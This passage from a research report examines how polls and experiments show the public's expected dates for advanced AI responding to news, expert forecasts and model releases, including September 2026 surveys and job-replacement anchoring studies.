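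News coverage of such forecasts may also confuse the public. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarizes a January 2026 post in which the project said its forecasters had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, so stories about them abandoning that date exaggerated the change.

### The news of September 2026

In September 2026 several AI companies called for slower development, and an Anthropic researcher publicly quit, fearing that AI could wipe out humanity. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 US adults over the four days to 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% said they had followed the news of these calls, 55% thought slowing down would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad.

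The share who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll has a margin of error of three points. If the August poll's was about as large, the margin on the change is a little over four points, so the rise could easily be chance. It could also continue an older trend, since Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years.

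CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most were worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely.

Neither report includes results on when people expect advanced AI, and AP-NORC's question about pace doesn't measure this either. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's polling, where the share of respondents expecting AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose five points between August and late September. Other AI news also appeared in those weeks, so the rise is hard to attribute to a single event.

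Calls for a slowdown could move people's dates in either direction. Some people might infer that powerful AI must be close if the companies themselves are frightened, while others might expect it to take longer because the companies are going to slow down. Pollsters could separate these reactions by asking for one date assuming a slowdown and another assuming none.

### Experiments that told people what experts expect

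Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which they showed people AI news, a demonstration or an expert forecast and then asked when AGI would arrive. In a few similar experiments, they asked about jobs instead.

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected the arrival of AI capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The expected year was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no date. Everyone then estimated when automation would reach their own job and other people's.

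UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that reading texts with shorter timelines didn't meaningfully change when people expected job losses, but that people who read about AI's rapid development predicted automation somewhat sooner. Both can be true if reading any of the texts moved people's predictions slightly earlier, regardless of the year it gave. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reading any of the three texts also raised concern about job loss, but the shorter timelines generally raised it no more than the longer ones.

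If people without firm views adopted whatever date a survey showed them, the groups shown 2026 and 2060 should have given very different answers. The result is therefore some evidence that respondents don't anchor heavily on a pollster's examples. A small effect is still possible, because with about 610 people per group, the study could miss a difference of five percentage points between two groups. Participants may also not have believed the text. The researchers suggest that 2060 seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

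In *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how people react to an expert estimate. In May and June 2024 they asked full-time workers in the US and Japan what share of jobs generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years. The median answers were 10%, 20% and 30%. Respondents then read that a well-known study put the share at either 14% or 47%, with no date given, and answered again. The analysis covers 2,399 Americans and 1,726 Japanese.

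After reading the figure, 46% of American and 59% of Japanese respondents gave the same answer to the ten-year question as before. On the one-year question, about a fifth of Americans moved their answers away from the figure.

Aoki and colleagues estimated that people in the US moved their ten-year answer 0.07 points toward the expert figure they read for each point between that figure and their earlier answer. The two expert figures are 33 points apart, so reading the higher one instead of the lower one raised the answer by about 2.3 points.

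| Share of jobs replaced within | Effect of reading 47% instead of 14%, US | Effect in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | +0.7 points | +1.0 points |
| 5 years | +1.7 points | +2.3 points |
| 10 years | +2.3 points | +3.6 points |

These effects amount to expecting the same level of job replacement roughly one to two years sooner. The median share rises from 20% on the five-year question to 30% on the ten-year question, or two points a year, so an extra 2.3 points at ten years is equivalent to about one year, and an extra 3.6 points to a bit under two. This is a small response, given that the expert figures differed by more than a factor of three.

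Frightening material can change how people feel about AI without changing what they expect it to do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, and questioned them before and after. The readers came to see AI's effect on society as much less positive and had less faith in safety testing. But the data favored no change in a combined measure of whether AI will replace human work, which included whether it will match doctors and teachers in 10–20 years. The data were about seven times as likely if the reading had no effect on that measure as if it had one. The study was small and had no comparison group, so this is suggestive at best. Still, the September polls could also have recorded a change in mood without a change in expected dates.

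The other 718 participants read neutral articles about AI. Some versions described the systems as thinking and deciding, while others described them as software that people use. The two styles produced no detectable difference on the same measure of job replacement. This result gives little sign that a single article describing a chatbot as thinking brings readers' expected dates forward.

Using AI doesn't obviously make it seem more threatening either. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, in which using generative AI made people more positive about it and didn't increase their sense that their own jobs were at risk. People who come to an event to hear about AI's dangers may react differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average estimate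 of existential risk from AI among 89 people rose from 50.5% before an event at Harvard University to 56.9% after it. But 93% of them had agreed before the event that the risk should be a global priority, so they don't represent the public well.

*Anticipating AI*, a registered experiment on beliefs about technological progress and decisions about what to learn, may provide a more direct test. It was due to run from July 2025 to September 2026. Its researchers have kept the outcome measures hidden so that participants can't learn them.

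### Interviews just before and just after a release

When a company releases a model during a poll, researchers can compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after, since neither the pollster nor the respondents planned around the release. Political scientists use this design to study events such as terrorist attacks. No one seems to have published such a comparison for expected AI arrival dates.

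*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared 1,514 adults in Switzerland surveyed in January and February 2022 with 1,488 others surveyed in July and August 2023, and found lower acceptance of AI in the later group. The waves were 17 months apart, so they have the same problem as AIMS, and they measured acceptance of AI rather than when people expected advanced AI to arrive.

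Public First may already have data that could show whether the release of GPT-4 moved expectations. It polled 2,052 Americans about human-level AI on 8–19 March 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. If half of the respondents answered after the release, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 4.3 percentage points, small enough to detect a large effect. However, people who answer an online poll early may differ from those who answer late, and few Americans will have formed a view of GPT-4 within five days.

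A continuous survey would be better. If Jones's daily survey asked for a date, comparing the month before a release with the month after would detect a change of about eight points. Researchers could then check how often the answers change that much around dates with no notable release or news.

### Why the public might respond slowly

Low attention may explain why the public's dates move less than forecasters' do. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a survey in which 421 people who follow AI closely predicted what share of Americans would name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem in 2025. Their median forecast was 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%. In May 2026, the essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* noted that AI still hadn't entered Americans' top 20 issues.

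Few issues rank as a country's most important problem, so people can follow AI news without ranking AI above the cost of living. By September 2026, 69% said they had followed the calls for a slowdown. Inattention also can't explain the experiments, in which people had the information on screen and still changed their answers very little.

Many people may also have had no earlier date to give. In Public First's 2024 US poll, 28% said human-level AI already existed, and another 27% expected it by the end of the 2030s. Only the remaining 45% could raise the headline share. If a release persuaded one in ten of them, the share would rise by 4.5 points, not much more than the margin of error. This explains why the headline share is hard to move, but an impressive release should also move people into the "already" group. That group didn't grow between Public First's two polls, if the 28% figure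 is right for both, and YouGov's equivalent shrank between 2024 and 2026.

The vagueness of the concepts probably matters more. Someone who has never settled on a date for "human-level AI" has nothing to revise when a new model comes out, and makes up an answer when polled. On economic questions, people who form an expectation on the spot react more strongly to new information than those who already had one, but the effect fades sooner. If the same is true of dates for AI, a release could shift the public's answers for a few weeks and have almost no effect on a poll the following spring.

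Aoki and colleagues found that the expert figure had about three times as much effect on Americans who weren't confident in their ten-year answer as on those who were. Even those who weren't confident moved only about 15% of the way toward it. A working product may persuade people more than a sentence about a study does, but these experiments give little reason to expect a single news story to move the public's expected dates by years.
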